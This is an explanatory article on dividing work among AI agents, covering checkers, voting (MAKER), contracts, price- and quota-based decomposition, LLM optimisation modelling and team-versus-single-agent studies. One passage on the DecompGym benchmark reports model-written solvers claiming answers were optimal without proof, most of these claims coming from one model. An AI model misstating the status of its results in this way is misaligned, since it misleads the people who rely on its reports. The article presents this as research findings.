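Reducing false acceptances from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises the plan's chance of success from 35 to 90 per cent, and the worker needs only about one more attempt. Wrongly rejecting good work mostly costs money, so a planner with a limited budget for better checks should usually spend it on reducing false acceptances, at least until retries become expensive. The 100 per cent in the last row applies only to the criteria as written.

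The worker's quality matters even with a good checker. If p falls to 0.5 and the checker still lets through 1 in 100 wrong outputs, the plan's chance of success drops from 90 to 66 per cent, because the checker sees more wrong outputs and so passes more of them. On the 40-hour job, where each piece already succeeds 98.3 per cent of the time, even the checker with a = 0.1 raises the whole job's chance of success from 50 to about 93 per cent.

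All these figures assume independence, meaning that a second attempt at a sub-task has the same chance of success as the first, a mistake in one sub-task does not make mistakes in others more likely, and the checker is equally likely to miss any wrong output. The assumption about retries failed badly in METR's data. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was near 50 per cent, but another attempt would not have helped on the tasks it always failed. Nguyen and Fithian call it "certainly wrong" to treat all runs as independent once the time a task takes people is known, and their own model allows the results of repeated runs on the same task to be correlated.

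Suppose the average of 80 per cent comes from 32 sub-tasks that the worker always gets right and 8 that it always gets wrong. Retrying those 8 only gives the checker more chances to accept a wrong output. With a = 0.1 and up to three attempts, the checker has a 27 per cent chance of accepting a wrong output for each of the 8. The chance that it rejects every wrong output is only 8 per cent, and even then the planner has 8 unsolved sub-tasks. With unlimited retries, the checker would eventually accept a wrong output for all 8. This is a strong reason to limit retries, escalate early and use a different worker for the second attempt when one is available.

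### Checking everything in one place

A planner can also send all the outputs to one reviewer before combining them. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves a simple bound on how much this helps. Suppose n agents each do a separate sub-task and each makes an error with probability e. Banu defines the error amplification A as the chance that the combined result is wrong, divided by e. Then

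without a central checker: A ≤ n
with one that detects a share d of errors: A ≤ n(1 − d)

The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of each agent's chance of error. Without a checker, that sum is ne. With a checker, an error must both occur and go undetected, so each agent contributes e(1 − d) and the sum is ne(1 − d).

In Banu's example, three agents write parts of a software change and each has a 10 per cent error rate. Without review, the combined change is wrong 27.1 per cent of the time. A reviewer who catches half the errors reduces this to about 14.3 per cent.

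The theorem assumes that errors are independent, that one surviving error ruins the result, and that the reviewer catches about the same share of errors in every sub-task. It also assumes that every detected error is fixed. In practice somebody has to redo the work, and the replacement can also be wrong. With 40 sub-tasks, a 20 per cent error rate and a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors, Banu's model gives the plan a 45 per cent chance of being right. The retry formula gives 35 per cent, mainly because it counts wrong replacements that pass review.

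The bound is too loose to be much use for large plans. When e is 20 per cent, A can never exceed 5, so an upper bound of 40 doesn't help. Banu finds the direction of the result, though not its size, consistent with published measurements of error amplification. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that the benefit depends on d, so a central reviewer who can't recognise errors adds work but helps little.

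### Voting on a million steps

When no checker is available, several workers can sometimes do the same step. If their errors are independent, their agreement is evidence that the answer is right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea to an extreme with a system called MAKER.

They tested it on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, models working alone usually managed five or six disks before their success rate fell to zero.

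MAKER handles each move as follows:

1. **One agent gets one move.** It sees the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. It returns the next move and the position that results.
2. **The program discards suspect answers.** It rejects any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it.
3. **The remaining answers vote.** The program keeps asking for new answers until one has k more votes than any other.
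4. **The winner moves the puzzle forward.** Its resulting position becomes the input for the next agent.

The program discards long answers because they tend to come from muddled reasoning. At one step, for example, the model treated a disk as movable although another disk lay on top of it. It found three legal moves when there should have been only one under the strategy, and kept contradicting itself until it ran out of space. Around 10 per cent of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1 per cent of shorter ones.

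Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Switching every vote makes the wrong answer win by k, and the switched sequence is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as the original. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it is also the odds of the wrong answer winning.

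At p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, so a run of a million steps has about a 36 per cent chance of finishing without an error. With k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million steps, and that chance rises to 99 per cent. The average number of votes per step increases by only about a third, from about 3.1 to 4.1. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

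The formula also explains why each agent gets just one move. Voting depends on agents giving the same answer, and two agents that each write out 1,000 moves will rarely produce the same list. At p = 0.99, giving each agent 1,000 moves would make the run roughly 23,000 times as expensive.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of steps and estimated what each would cost for a 95 per cent chance of success. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and k = 3, which meant at least three answers per move. The run solved the 20-disk puzzle with no errors. It took more than 3.1 million answers in total, and few moves needed many more than three. They estimated that the small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. A reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made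 a mistake, because each answer is more expensive.

### What made the puzzle suitable

The paper acknowledges that a short conventional program can solve Towers of Hanoi. The experiment was meant to test whether language models could carry out a very long procedure, and it shows convincingly that they can. It provides less evidence about planning, because the researchers supplied both the steps and the strategy. In the pump housing example, adding up the masses of the parts only requires following a given procedure, but deciding where the ribs should go requires planning.

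The puzzle also made each handover easy. Besides the position of the 20 disks, the next agent needed only the rules, strategy and previous move, which the program supplied. Banu shows that in a sequence of dependent steps, a summary that omits relevant information creates extra work at every handover, because the receiver has to reconstruct what is missing. A design agent's reasons for choosing a rib layout are much harder to pass on in full than a list of disks.

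Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to remove the need for steps given in advance. In a more general version of MAKER, some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and further agents solve the pieces and vote on how to combine them. With gpt-4.1-mini, it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95 per cent on six-digit numbers once k was high enough. This is progress, but multiplication has one exact answer and well-known ways to split it.

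Voting is much harder when right answers can look different. Two programs may do the same job without sharing a line of code, and two good factory layouts may place every machine differently. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five answers raised scores by only 2 percentage points on a set of short Python problems and 0.5 points on a test of calling software functions. Its system instead ran the candidate answers and used the results to choose one. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model decide which answers are equivalent, though its mistakes would then affect every vote.

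Voting makes errors more likely when the wrong answer is more likely than the right one. At p = 0.4, a single answer is right 40 per cent of the time, but a vote with k = 3 is right only 23 per cent of the time, and with k = 10 less than 2 per cent. The planner can't detect this from the votes, because a large majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer. It needs to measure p on similar steps whose answers it already knows. A good average p isn't enough, because a single step with p below 0.5 can ruin an otherwise almost perfect run.

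### When workers and checkers share mistakes

If errors in MAKER had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps. There were many more such steps when long answers were allowed and badly formatted ones were repaired. Discarding these suspect answers removed some of the shared errors, which mattered more than the slight drop in the average error rate.

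Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, more than any other. In both published examples of its wrong answers, the model read one peg upside down, mistook disk 14 for the top disk when it was really disk 2, and illegally moved disk 13 onto that peg. The two answers differed only in how they recorded the result. MAKER compared whole answers, so it counted their votes separately. If it had compared only the moves, those votes would have counted together against the right answer.

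A simple program could have rejected that move immediately by comparing the sizes of two disks. Where a sound checker is available, it makes sense to use it before any vote, because the checker is no more likely to accept an illegal move when several agents propose it.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory for this kind of local checking and places MAKER within it. In that theory, work may be missing but is never wrong without anyone knowing, and the paper shows how networks of checks can recover what is missing. It describes MAKER as matching the theory only in structure, because MAKER relies on repeated random answers rather than checks that are certain. The theory doesn't cover debates between language models, whose messages can be persuasive and wrong.

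Without a sound checker, the planner can try to make errors less alike. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote or using different models. *DIANOIA* gave its workers different roles, such as a minimalist and a sceptic, and measured a correlation of about −0.15 between their successes, so one worker tended to succeed slightly more often where another failed. This result is encouraging, but it comes from tests of one system. Giving the same model a new role also may not remove a mistake it learned in training.

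Checkers can share mistakes as well. Suppose a plan with 40 sub-tasks uses three checkers, each with r = 0.05 and a = 0.1, and accepts an output only if all three agree. If their errors are independent, a wrong output passes once in 1,000 times, and the plan's chance of success rises from 35 per cent with one checker to 99 per cent with three. If all three miss the same wrong outputs, the chance stays at 35 per cent and the two extra checkers don't help.

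Requiring checkers to agree can also make a system reject correct work. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of agents searching for proofs of an open mathematical problem, traces one failure to a system that required a unanimous verdict and treated a checker's technical error as a rejection. Under such a rule, one broken checker can block every correct proof. The planner should record "no verdict" separately from "rejected" and repair the checker before asking a worker to redo the proof.

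The same system stored its checkers' criticisms in memory for later attempts. A wrong criticism could mislead those attempts, and an open problem has no known answer that would reveal the mistake. Retries are then no longer independent, because they all start with the same false information. A planner can limit the damage by storing each criticism with its evidence and by making some attempts without access to the stored criticisms.

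## When sound parts make a sound plan

A plan can fail even when every worker succeeds and every checker is sound, because two sub-tasks may not fit together. The two grid teams, for example, each counted on 30 of the 40 available transformers. Whether sound parts make a sound plan depends on where the planner divides the problem and on what each part guarantees to the others. For some kinds of problem, mathematicians have proved that the parts will fit.

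### Where to divide

The economist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system *nearly decomposable* if the links inside its parts are much stronger than the links between them. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

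In the short run, each room behaves almost independently. In the long run, it depends on the other rooms only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. A planner should likewise keep strongly linked decisions in the same sub-task and pass only summaries between sub-tasks. For example, a transmission study needs a region's total demand in each hour, but not the demand of every household.

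Simon also shows how much a planner can gain from checking parts separately. A safe with ten dials and 100 settings per dial has 100¹⁰ combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar needs about 500. The clicks let the burglar check each dial separately, which helps this much only because the correct setting of one dial doesn't depend on the others.

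A rough calculation shows how strong a link between sub-tasks can be before splitting stops working. Suppose one team sets the wall thickness of a motor housing, another sets the fin height, and they take turns revising. An error of 1 mm in the walls shifts the fin team's answer by *a* mm, and an error of 1 mm in the fins shifts the wall team's answer by *b* mm. Each full round multiplies the remaining error by *ab*. If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, one round removes 99 per cent of the error. If both are 0.9, the same reduction takes 22 rounds. If both are above 1, the error grows every round, and one team should make both decisions.

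Simon admits that few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thinks many in nature and society are. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises non-linearity as a problem for his view. In a power grid, for example, a line between two regions may carry so little power that planners can ignore it, until another line fails and its load shifts onto this one. Planners therefore have to measure such links under failure as well as in normal operation.

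### What each part assumes and guarantees

Systems engineers describe the links with *assume-guarantee contracts*. Each contract lists the conditions a part relies on and what the part will deliver under those conditions. Suppose a coolant pump delivers at least 5 litres a minute if its supply is between 11 and 13 volts, and the battery supplies between 11.5 and 12.8 volts if the air is warmer than −20 °C. The battery's guarantee meets the pump's assumption, so together they deliver at least 5 litres a minute in air above −20 °C. No part controls the air temperature, so it becomes an assumption in the contract for the whole system.

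A contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard definition. If A is the set of behaviours that satisfy the assumptions and G is the set that the guarantee allows, then

C₂ refines C₁ if A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁

A pump that runs on 10 to 14 volts and delivers at least 6 litres a minute refines the old contract, so the company can install it without rechecking anything that relied only on that contract. A pump that delivers 8 litres a minute but needs at least 12 volts does not refine it, because the battery may supply only 11.5 volts. Refinement lets separate teams work at the same time, because each can change its own part as long as the new contract refines the old one.

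The same algebra can specify a missing part. *Pacti* (2023), a tool for working with contracts, takes the contract for the whole system and the contract for the existing parts, and computes their *quotient*, which states what the remaining part has to do. A planner could use this to write the criterion for a sub-task it has not yet assigned.

### Assumptions that go in a circle

A plan can fail even if every assumption matches another part's guarantee. Suppose the motor controller keeps the current below 50 amps as long as the coolant stays below 70 °C, and the cooling circuit keeps the coolant below 70 °C as long as the current stays below 50 amps. Each part guarantees what the other assumes. Yet a motor running at 80 amps with coolant at 95 °C breaks neither contract, because both assumptions are false and so neither guarantee applies.

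The definitions make this visible. A contract counts as kept whenever its assumption fails. If I means "the current is within its limit" and T means "the temperature is within its limit", the two contracts together guarantee

(I or not T) and (T or not I)

which is true when both limits hold, and equally true when neither does.

When two parts depend on each other's guarantees, one remedy is to make one guarantee unconditional, such as with a fuse that cuts the current at 50 amps whatever the temperature. Another is to ensure that the system starts within both limits and that each part stays within its limit for at least a moment after the other exceeds its own. Neither part can then be the first to fail. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport's *Composing Specifications* (1993) is a classic treatment of this kind of reasoning.

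Plans can contain the same loop. A northern team may justify a new line by assuming a southern power station opens in 2031, while the station's lenders assume the line will be ready by then. Both documents can pass review even though neither project gets built. The dependency graph won't show the loop if each side worked from an assumed date instead of waiting for the other's output. The planner has to trace every assumption back to a guarantee that doesn't depend on it.

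Engineers have started to write contracts for language-model agents. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A monitor checks the agent's tool calls against the contract while the agent works. But the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no general method for verifying a system of many agents from the properties of each one, and described contracts for models with unpredictable outputs as an open challenge.

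With a sound checker, the planner can still guarantee that any output leaving a sub-task meets its criterion, but the other sub-tasks must then be able to handle getting no output. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) divides the work in a similar way for software. Agents judge what each function should assume and deliver, and a conventional program searches for violations up to a fixed bound. This method found bugs in real drivers that were too large to check in one piece.

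### Five parts and a gap

The parts' contracts must also be strict enough, taken together, to guarantee that the whole works. Suppose five metal plates must fit side by side in a slot 0.3 mm wider than their combined nominal thickness, and each plate passes inspection if it is within 0.1 mm of its nominal thickness. If every plate is 0.1 mm too thick, all five pass, but the stack is 0.5 mm over its nominal thickness and 0.2 mm too thick for the slot. An assembly can also fail if a model puts a perfectly made part in the wrong place.

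The worst case is rare if the errors are independent. Engineers then often combine tolerances by *root-sum-square*:

√(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22 mm

On this estimate, the stack varies by ±0.22 mm, so it fits the gap. If ±0.1 mm represents three standard deviations of a normal distribution centred on the correct thickness, about one assembly in 35,000 will be too thick for the gap.

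That figure holds only if the plates don't share an error. If one worn tool makes every plate 0.07 mm too thick, every plate still passes, but every stack is 0.35 mm too long. Root-sum-square fails here for the same reason that several checkers fail when they all miss the same mistakes.

To guarantee the fit, the planner can divide the 0.3 mm among the plates and allow each ±0.06 mm. Tighter tolerances cost more, so the company may prefer to keep ±0.1 mm, measure every finished stack and replace a plate if needed. The planner can find the problem before anyone cuts metal by adding the five tolerances. It should run the same check for every coupling constraint, whether the shared quantity is length, mass, money or time.

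### Sharing a stock by price

Giving each part a fixed allowance of a shared resource is safe but can be wasteful, because the planner may not know which part needs the resource most. In 1960 George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a method in which solving a central problem produces prices for the shared resource, and those prices are then used to solve each part.

Suppose a northern and a southern region share 10 transformers, which we treat as divisible. Another transformer is worth 10 − x million euros to the north if it already has x, and 8 − y million euros to the south if it already has y. The centre doesn't need to know either formula. It announces a price, and each region asks for transformers until the next one is worth less than the price.

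At a price of 2, the north asks for 8 and the south for 6, which is 4 too many. At a price of 6, they ask for 4 and 2, which leaves 4 over. At a price of 4, they ask for 6 and 4, which uses the stock exactly. This split is worth 10x − x²/2 = 42 to the north, with x = 6, and 8y − y²/2 = 24 to the south, with y = 4, for a total of 66. No other split is worth more, because each region values its last transformer at 4 and would value an extra one at less.

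The centre has to change the price in small enough steps. If it starts at 2 and raises the price by a quarter of the excess demand each time, the price goes to 3, 3.5 and 3.75 and approaches 4. If it changes the price by the full excess each time, the price jumps to 6, falls back to 2 and repeats this forever.

Dantzig and Wolfe's method avoids guessing the size of these steps. The centre keeps every plan that the regions have returned and solves a small *master problem* to find the best weighted mix of those plans within the stock. Solving it also produces a new price, which the centre sends to the regions. Each region returns the plan that gives it the most value after paying for its transformers. The centre adds any new plan that would improve the mix and repeats the process until none would, at which point the mix is the best possible. Adding plans only as they become useful is also known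 as *column generation*.

When all the values and limits are linear, each region has a finite number of basic plans to offer, so the process must end. Curved values like those above can also work if the problem is *convex*, which here means that any mix of two workable plans is also workable and that each extra transformer is worth no more than the last. *Coalition Formation with Limited Information Sharing for Local Energy Management* (2026) relies on convexity for the standard proof that its method converges. Each coalition member solves its own energy problem while a coordinator updates the prices that keep supply and demand in balance.

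### Sharing a stock by quotas and cuts

In Jacques Benders's 1962 method, the centre fixes certain decisions, then uses the results to revise them. *A Tutorial on Multi-time Scale Optimization Models and Algorithms* (2025) recommends this method when a few central variables complicate an otherwise separable problem, and the price method when the complication comes from shared constraints. A planner can turn a shared constraint, such as the transformer stock, into central variables by giving each region a quota.

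Each region then reports the value of its quota and the value of one more transformer. From these, the centre derives a *cut*, an upper limit on what any other quota could be worth to that region. Suppose both regions get 5 transformers, and the north reports that its quota is worth 37.5 and that one more transformer would be worth 5. Since each additional transformer is worth less than the one before, the north's value can't exceed 37.5 + 5(x − 5) for any quota x. The centre collects these cuts, chooses the quotas that look best under all of them, and asks the regions to report again. If a region can't work with its quota, it returns a cut that rules the quota out.

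| Round | Quotas sent (north, south) | Total value returned | Value of one more | Best plan so far | No plan can exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 65 | 5, 3 | 65 | 75 |
| 2 | 10, 0 | 50 | 0, 8 | 65 | 70 |
| 3 | 7.5, 2.5 | 63.75 | 2.5, 5.5 | 65 | 67.5 |
| 4 | 6.25, 3.75 | 65.94 | 3.75, 4.25 | 65.94 | 66.25 |

After four rounds, the centre has a plan worth 65.94 and knows that no plan is worth more than 66.25. It could stop here or continue towards 66. Hungarian economists tried a quota-based scheme of this general kind on their national plan in the 1960s.

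The next table compares the two methods.

| | Prices (Dantzig and Wolfe) | Quotas and cuts (Benders) |
|---|---|---|
| The centre sends | A price for each shared resource | Values for the central decisions, such as quotas |
| Each part returns | Its best plan at those prices | The value of its quota and of one more unit, or a reason why the quota can't work |
| The centre checks | Whether any new plan would improve the mix | Whether the best plan so far reaches the limit set by the cuts |
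| The classical method is sure to find the best plan | When the problem is linear | When the regional problems are linear |

### When a region needs all or nothing

Real projects are often all-or-nothing. Suppose the south can use either 0 or 7 transformers, because its new substation needs a complete set, and that the set is worth 31.5 to it, or 4.5 per transformer. Then no price leads the two regions to ask for exactly 10 in total. At any price below 4.5, the south asks for 7 and the north asks for more than 5.5, so the total is above 12.5. At any price above 4.5, the south asks for none and the north asks for fewer than 5.5, so the total is below 5.5. At exactly 4.5, the south is equally satisfied with 0 or 7, so the total is either 5.5 or 12.5.

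A best split still exists, with 3 going to the north and 7 to the south. It is worth 25.5 + 31.5 = 57, compared with 50 if the north gets all 10. At a price of 7, the north would ask for exactly 3, but the south would ask for nothing.

In this case, the Dantzig-Wolfe master problem gives the north 5.5 transformers and the south 64 per cent of a substation, for an apparent value of 60.125, without reporting an error. A mix like this can make sense for megawatt-hours or tonnes of steel, but not for a building.

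The cuts can also be wrong. A quota of 5 is useless to the south, so the south reports a value of zero. Adding one more would not change that, so the usual formula implies that no quota is worth anything to the south. This cut is false and would rule out the best plan. Planners need cuts built for all-or-nothing choices, and these are harder to derive.

One solution is *branching*, in which the planner solves each case separately. The total is 57 if the south gets 7 and the north gets 3, and 50 if the south gets none. Forty such choices could produce 2⁴⁰ cases, about a trillion, but a solver can discard a case as soon as the upper limit on its value falls below the value of a plan already found. *Branch-and-price* combines this search with column generation.

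The centre can also repair the answer itself. At a price just below 4.5, the north asks for about 5.5 and the other region for about 7, and the centre can cut the north back to 3. If it instead cancelled the substation and left the north with 5.5, the plan would be worth only about 40, so the planner has to check the repaired plan's value as well as its feasibility.

The planner can use the price calculation to judge how good a repair is. At a price of 4.5, the north can gain at most 15.125 after paying, the south can gain nothing, and selling 10 transformers brings in 45, for a total of 60.125. No feasible plan can be worth more, because either a region would have to gain more than its maximum at that price or the regions would have to buy more than 10 transformers. The repaired plan is worth 57, so it is at most 5.2 per cent below the best. A planner that accepts a gap of 6 per cent can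 stop without exploring more cases.

### Models that write the optimisation problem

All of this assumes that someone has written the problem as variables, constraints and a value to maximise. Language models can now do much of this work and leave the calculation to a solver. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on ten kinds of problem at steadily larger sizes. Accuracy stayed high or fell only slightly when the models wrote code for a solver, but dropped sharply when they reasoned in text alone. Giving them tools for arithmetic didn't fix this, because their answers still broke constraints that applied to the whole problem. Even with a solver, the models' weakest step was writing the constraints.

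A missing constraint is dangerous because the code still runs. If a model left the shared stock limit out of the original transformer problem, the solver would correctly report a best value of 82, but the plan would use 18 transformers when the company has only 10.

Success rates vary widely with the type of problem. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, lists best results of 97.3 per cent on simple linear word problems, 57 per cent on industrial ones, and 31.1 per cent on a set of retail problems that combine several constraints. The first two come from LLMOPT, a system published in 2025. The survey treats such figures as optimistic because 15 to 54 per cent of the benchmarks' reference answers contain errors. People checked the retail set's answers by hand, so its low score is probably the most informative of the three.

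Most of the older test problems are also small. *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark* (2026) found that they often have only 4 to 120 variables and constraints, and introduced a harder set called MIPLIB-NL. According to *OptSkills* (2026), MIPLIB-NL has 223 problems, which can reach between a thousand and a million variables and constraints. *MiniOpt* (2026) reports that a small model solved a MIPLIB-NL problem with more than 1,620 variables, but that larger models didn't consistently solve larger problems. It suggests that difficulty depends on how constraints interact as well as on size.

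Running the code and revising it helps. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,634 problems with 11 versions of Qwen, a family of open models. Average accuracy rose for every version, in one case by about 49 percentage points. Trying another method can also help. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on MIPLIB-NL using a general solver, exact algorithms written for the problem, and approximate search. Each approach solved some problems that the others missed, so a planner has reason to try another when one fails on a sub-task.

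### Models that split the problem

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write the splitting methods themselves. Twelve models wrote solvers for 81 problems, of which 45 required Benders's method and 36 required column generation. To pass, a solver had to finish within 60 seconds, return a feasible answer within 1 per cent of the best, and use the required method. GPT-6 Astra, one of the twelve, judged the last condition by reading the code in separate sessions.

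On the first attempt, 853 of 972 solvers (87.8 per cent) passed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed on all 81 problems. This is a strong result for methods that are hard to implement, though the problems were synthetic and of moderate size. The task also named the method, so the result is weaker evidence of whether a model would choose a good way to split an unfamiliar problem.

Across all attempts, the judge rejected 108 solvers for their method, although 93 of them had returned answers that passed every other check. Most of the 108 presented an answer as the best without proving it. In nearly all of those cases, a column-generation solver had found the best combination of the plans on its list but did not account for plans it had never generated.

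The transformer example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the centre has tried prices of 4, 4.5 and 5. The north has offered to take 6, 5.5 or 5, and the south 7 or 0. The best combination that fits the stock is 6 for the north and 0 for the south, worth 42. A solver will correctly label this optimal for the list of offers, but the list doesn't include the split worth 57.

In one *DecompGym* problem, Claude Sonnet 5's solver cut an order from 87 pieces of stock and correctly reported this as optimal, but without checking. Column generation gives a lower limit on the number of pieces by allowing fractions of a cutting pattern. Because the actual number must be whole, a limit of 86.4 would prove that 87 is optimal, while a limit of 85.9 would leave open the possibility of an answer with 86. After reading the judge's explanation, the model added a comparison with this limit and returned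 the same 87-piece answer with a proof.

Claude Sonnet 5 made 92 of the 96 unproved claims, so the problem was mostly limited to one model. Specific feedback usually fixed it. When the judge had rejected a method and the model received advice based on the judge's reasons, 41 of 44 next attempts passed every check, compared with 25 of 64 when the model was told only that its answer wasn't good enough. A planner should therefore ask for the limit as well as the answer, and return both when it rejects the work. Cheng and colleagues didn't review the accepted solvers by hand, so the judge may have let some faulty ones through.

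A proof of convergence doesn't show that each region's model is correct. Suppose a language model writes the south's model and overstates the value of another transformer as 12 − y. The code runs, its plans are feasible, and the proof still holds for the model as written. The price settles at 6, with 4 transformers for the north and 6 for the south. Under the south's true values, this split is worth 62, while the best split is worth 66.

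Xu, Wang and Dinh (2026), in *OptiLoop*, studied errors of this kind at Amazon. A language model wrote a program to represent one party in a supply chain, and a coordinator exchanged prices and proposed plans between that program and a trusted, hand-written one. On 40 test cases, programs that had gone through ordinary local checks matched the intended costs 66 per cent of the time, and the joint plan came within 0.1 per cent of the best possible 68.5 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues then added a short trial negotiation, a code inspection and a round of repairs, which raised both figures to 80 per cent. Giving the model lessons from earlier cases raised them to 93 and 89 per cent.

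The trial negotiation tests, among other things, whether the program's requests move in the right direction when the price changes. It wouldn't necessarily catch the south's error, because a region that overstates its needs still requests less as the price rises. The code inspection looks for other faults, such as a cost that appears in the data but not in the program. Of 13 cases still wrong after local checks, inspection alone recovered 4, negotiation alone recovered 5, and the two together recovered 8.

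The extra work raised the average time per case from 51 to 95 seconds, or to 67 with the stored lessons. That is a small increase for a program that a company will use many times. But the cases were invented, and every program negotiated with the same kind of trusted partner, so two generated programs might do worse together. Some of the remaining errors came from descriptions with more than one reasonable meaning, for example about how two products share a warehouse. A negotiation can reveal that a program behaves oddly, but someone at the company has to say which meaning the company intended.

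## Split work compared with a single agent

Even when a task is split well, workers need instructions, someone has to combine their results, and no worker sees everything the others have found. Giving the whole job to one agent avoids these problems. Researchers have compared the two approaches on the same tasks and found that which works better depends heavily on the kind of work.

### Five ways to organise the same task

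*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested five arrangements with the same instructions and tools. In the first, one agent works alone. In the *independent* arrangement, three agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In the *centralised* arrangement, a planner divides the task among three agents and reviews what they return, for up to five rounds. In the *decentralised* arrangement, three agents debate their answers with none of them in charge. The *hybrid* arrangement is a centralised team whose members can also message one another.

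The study tested these arrangements on six sets of tasks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which leaves 260 configurations. The study first appeared in December 2025, and a 2026 revision expanded it to this size. Its strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the success rates are now out of date.

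| Kind of task | Success of one agent | Change with independent agents | Change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

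The changes are relative, so the gain of 80.8 per cent means success in finance rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. Debate worked best for web research (+9.2 per cent) and office tasks (+5.6 per cent). The average change across all tasks and all four kinds of team was −0.3 per cent. The figures in the last two rows are rough because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

The finance questions suited a team because their parts didn't depend on one another. On a question about a merger, one agent could read regulatory news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. In Minecraft, crafting a wall from a stone called diorite takes three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instant and every agent could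 already see the inventory, so only the third did anything useful. Kim and colleagues rate the two sets of tasks as almost equally complex, which suggests that the difference comes from how much each step depends on the last.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single agent extra rounds and matched the total reasoning at about 4,800 tokens per attempt. This match doesn't seem to cover all the tokens used. Overall, single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often (46.6 and 46.3 per cent), but the single agents had three times as many successes per token. The teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, so part of the gain in finance may come from extra computation.

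### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, debating agents 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The figure for a single agent is 1. They call this *trace-level error amplification*. It measures how much extra computational work coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the record of each run. The definition fits the highest figure poorly, since independent agents exchange no messages and the study's list of error types shows no coordination failures among them.

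A second measure, *task-level* amplification, is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Independent agents failed 63 per cent of the time overall and single agents 53.4 per cent, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. Kim and colleagues put this measure at 1.1 to 1.3. Banu's bound on a central checker also concerns failure rates, so it is closer to this second measure.

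### Three proposed causes

One proposed cause of the losses is the extra work of coordination when a task needs many tools, but the link with tools is doubtful. Members of a team share a fixed budget, so sending messages leaves less of it for working out how to use the tools. Coordination does add turns. A centralised team took 27.7 on average and a hybrid team 44.3, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. But centralised teams lost only 1.2 per cent on office tasks with 16 tools, and 19.2 per cent on command-line tasks with 2. The statistical evidence for the link also weakens once the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same set of tasks. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed, then rises from 0.002 to 0.205.

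The next cause is that a team has little to gain where one agent already does well. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. The Minecraft and bug-fixing results fit this rule, and it held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the bug-fixing and command-line sets. It is only a tendency, since debate helped on office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues describe this ceiling as their most robust finding, but the term for it does not pass their strictest test (p = 0.105). The result that does pass is that teams do well on the tasks where one agent does well.

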